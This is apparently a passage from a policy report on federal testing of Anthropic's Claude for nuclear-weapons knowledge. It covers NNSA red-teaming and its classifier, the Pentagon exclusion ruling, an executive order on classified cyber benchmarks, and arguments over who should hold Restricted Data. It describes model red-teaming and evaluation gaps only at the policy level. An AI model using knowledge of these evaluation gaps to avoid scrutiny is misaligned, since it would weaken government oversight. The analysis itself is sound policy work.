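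In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on procurement security. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a national-security risk in the Pentagon's information systems, whether the department or its contractors used it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic was weighing its options.

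That ruling concerns the Pentagon's supply chain. NNSA is part of DOE, so the ruling doesn't by itself stop the agency from testing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's transition away from the model was by then about 90% complete, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge.

DOE has published no such figure and has not announced the outcome of its review. As of early December 2026, neither NNSA nor Anthropic had said publicly whether the nuclear tests stopped in February or, if they did, whether they later resumed. Anthropic dropped the nuclear section from its system cards, but it had a separate reason to do so, so the omission doesn't show whether the tests stopped.

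The tests could have continued under an exception in the June memorandum. In it, Trump told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with his AI policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able to switch off or block an AI system that the military depends on, which is close to Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic. But an agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, and "test and evaluation arrangements" are among the listed grounds. DOE could therefore remove Claude from its offices and still test it. The agency would report the exception to two of the President's assistants, so the public might never hear of it. There is no evidence that DOE has used this exception.

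An NNSA official planning a new round of tests would also have had trouble predicting where Anthropic would stand with the administration when the results came in. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes a thaw led by the White House, followed by another clash in June that took Anthropic's models offline. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required the company to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. In September, Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had questioned in February whether "careful analysis or political considerations" lay behind national security decisions. The frequent reversals may matter as much as the motive for a testing program that needs years of steady work.

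### Executive Order 14409

Three days before he replaced NSM-25, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order sets up classified testing of AI models, but only for their ability to carry out cyberattacks and related work.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a secret benchmark and choose a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models exceed the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly avoids creating a licensing requirement. CBS News (2026) reported that the administration finalized the framework in August but had not released it by 10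 September.

The order names neither DOE nor NNSA. A new model that is mediocre at hacking but unusually good at explaining weapons physics would fall below the threshold, and its developer would have no reason under this framework to show it to the government early.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, raised this problem on the day of the order. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), the institute's Theo Bearman calls the focus on cyber capabilities "understandable" but wants the threshold to reflect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities too. Otherwise, Bearman argues, the government could fail to see other dangers until they materialize.

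The order gives no reason for its narrow scope, though some are easy to guess. Hacking was the most visible danger in mid-2026. The institute had titled its recommendations "After Mythos", a reference to an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Cyber tests are also easier to automate than nuclear ones, which need a specialist to interpret the answers. The White House may also have assumed that NNSA and the Commerce Department's agreements with developers already covered nuclear risk. If so, the assumption was weak, because Trump withdrew the instruction behind NNSA's testing that same week.

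Even if nuclear weapons were added to the benchmark, testers would need enough time. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year before they began work on safeguards, but the order allows only 30 days. Testing a second model would take less time because the agency would already have its questions. However, Bearman notes that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time developers give them.

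In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside validation. NNSA is in a similar position because it wrote the nuclear indicators and then confirmed that the classifier followed them. Liu suggests using federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors, since they have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. These centers could also supply the cleared outsiders needed to look for gaps in the indicator list, if DOE gave them access to the relevant Restricted Data.

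### The White House Accord and Congress

Four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic joined five other companies in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the document as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices.

The commitments are voluntary, so they create no legal duty to test a model for nuclear risks. Anthropic could let an outside auditor check whether its nuclear classifier is still running and how much traffic it covers, which the company has not disclosed. But an auditor without access to Restricted Data could not tell whether the indicators are the right ones.

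Congress would have to pass a law to make testing a lasting requirement. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers of advanced models take part in a DOE-run evaluation program. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

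The Congressional Research Service's analysis of the June order warns that under a voluntary system, major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. A statute could require developers to take part, and a president could not cancel it with a social media post. It would do less about narrow criteria and short reviews, because DOE could satisfy a badly written law with a brief test on a few easy questions, and secrecy would keep the public from noticing.

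### AI for NNSA's own work

NNSA has expanded its own use of AI. The cloud system for Secret Restricted Data that it announced in June 2026 will host its first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national program Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. NNSA lists digital engineering, simulation and data analysis among the system's uses. In the June memorandum, Trump also told the Secretary of Energy to apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission.

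Using AI for weapons engineering is different from testing models for public risk. An engineer who runs a simulation with AI needs accurate results and a system that doesn't leak information, while a red-teamer wants to know what a stranger could learn from the public version of a model.

The two kinds of work could still affect each other. Once NNSA has secure systems that can run commercial models, adding a nuclear-risk test should cost less than setting up the first pilot did. But both kinds of work need people who understand nuclear weapons and language models, and there can't be many of them. An agency whose own projects depend on a company's model might also be slower to report that the model is dangerous. NNSA has shown no sign of either problem.

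### Private companies and nuclear secrets

More fundamentally, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute questions whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to such sensitive national security data at all. Together with her argument about the classifier, which the AI Now Institute reports, this objection creates a dilemma for Anthropic. Its safeguard has little to protect if the company holds no secrets, but any secrets it gains through the partnership could also leak from Anthropic.

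The usual argument for involving government is that nobody can judge a model's nuclear answers without secret knowledge. Wendin Smith of NNSA called the testing a "national security imperative". Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* argues that such partnerships "combine the complementary strengths of industry and government".

This reply establishes that someone must have both the model and the secrets, but that someone doesn't have to be the company. In the tests, NNSA brought Claude to the secret information and gave Anthropic only general results and a list that can be read without a clearance. If the partners have described this accurately, Khlaaf's objection to private access is a weak argument against the tests themselves, but it is still a good reason to ask for the terms of the agreement, which neither partner has published.

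Her objection is stronger against closer forms of cooperation. Anthropic could build a better classifier if some of its staff knew why NNSA considered an answer dangerous, and the obvious way to allow that is to get them security clearances. But cleared employees would still know the secrets when they returned to their work at Anthropic, and may later move to a competitor. Running a company's model on a weapons laboratory's computers creates a different risk. If the laboratory trained the model further on Restricted Data, the model's parameters could contain secrets, and the laboratory could never return that copy to the developer. The Atomic Energy Act binds private companies and their employees, so "largely unregulated" describes their AI work better than their handling of nuclear secrets. But the Act doesn't limit the influence a company gains when a weapons agency comes to rely on it.

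Hegseth also worried about influence, but from the opposite political direction. In February he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", as Liang reports. Tests that NNSA runs by itself on a copy of the model largely avoid both problems, because the company learns no secrets and the agency's other work doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. However, Anthropic then has to repair weaknesses that it can't see.

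As a compromise, a few Anthropic employees could get clearances and work only inside NNSA's facilities. They would watch the tests, help the agency draw out the model's full abilities, and write unclassified instructions for their colleagues, which NNSA would review before release. For some years afterward, they would not help train models, to limit what could leak into a future one. Anthropic would probably find it hard to spare them, and after February 2026 the employees might reasonably wonder how long their access would last.
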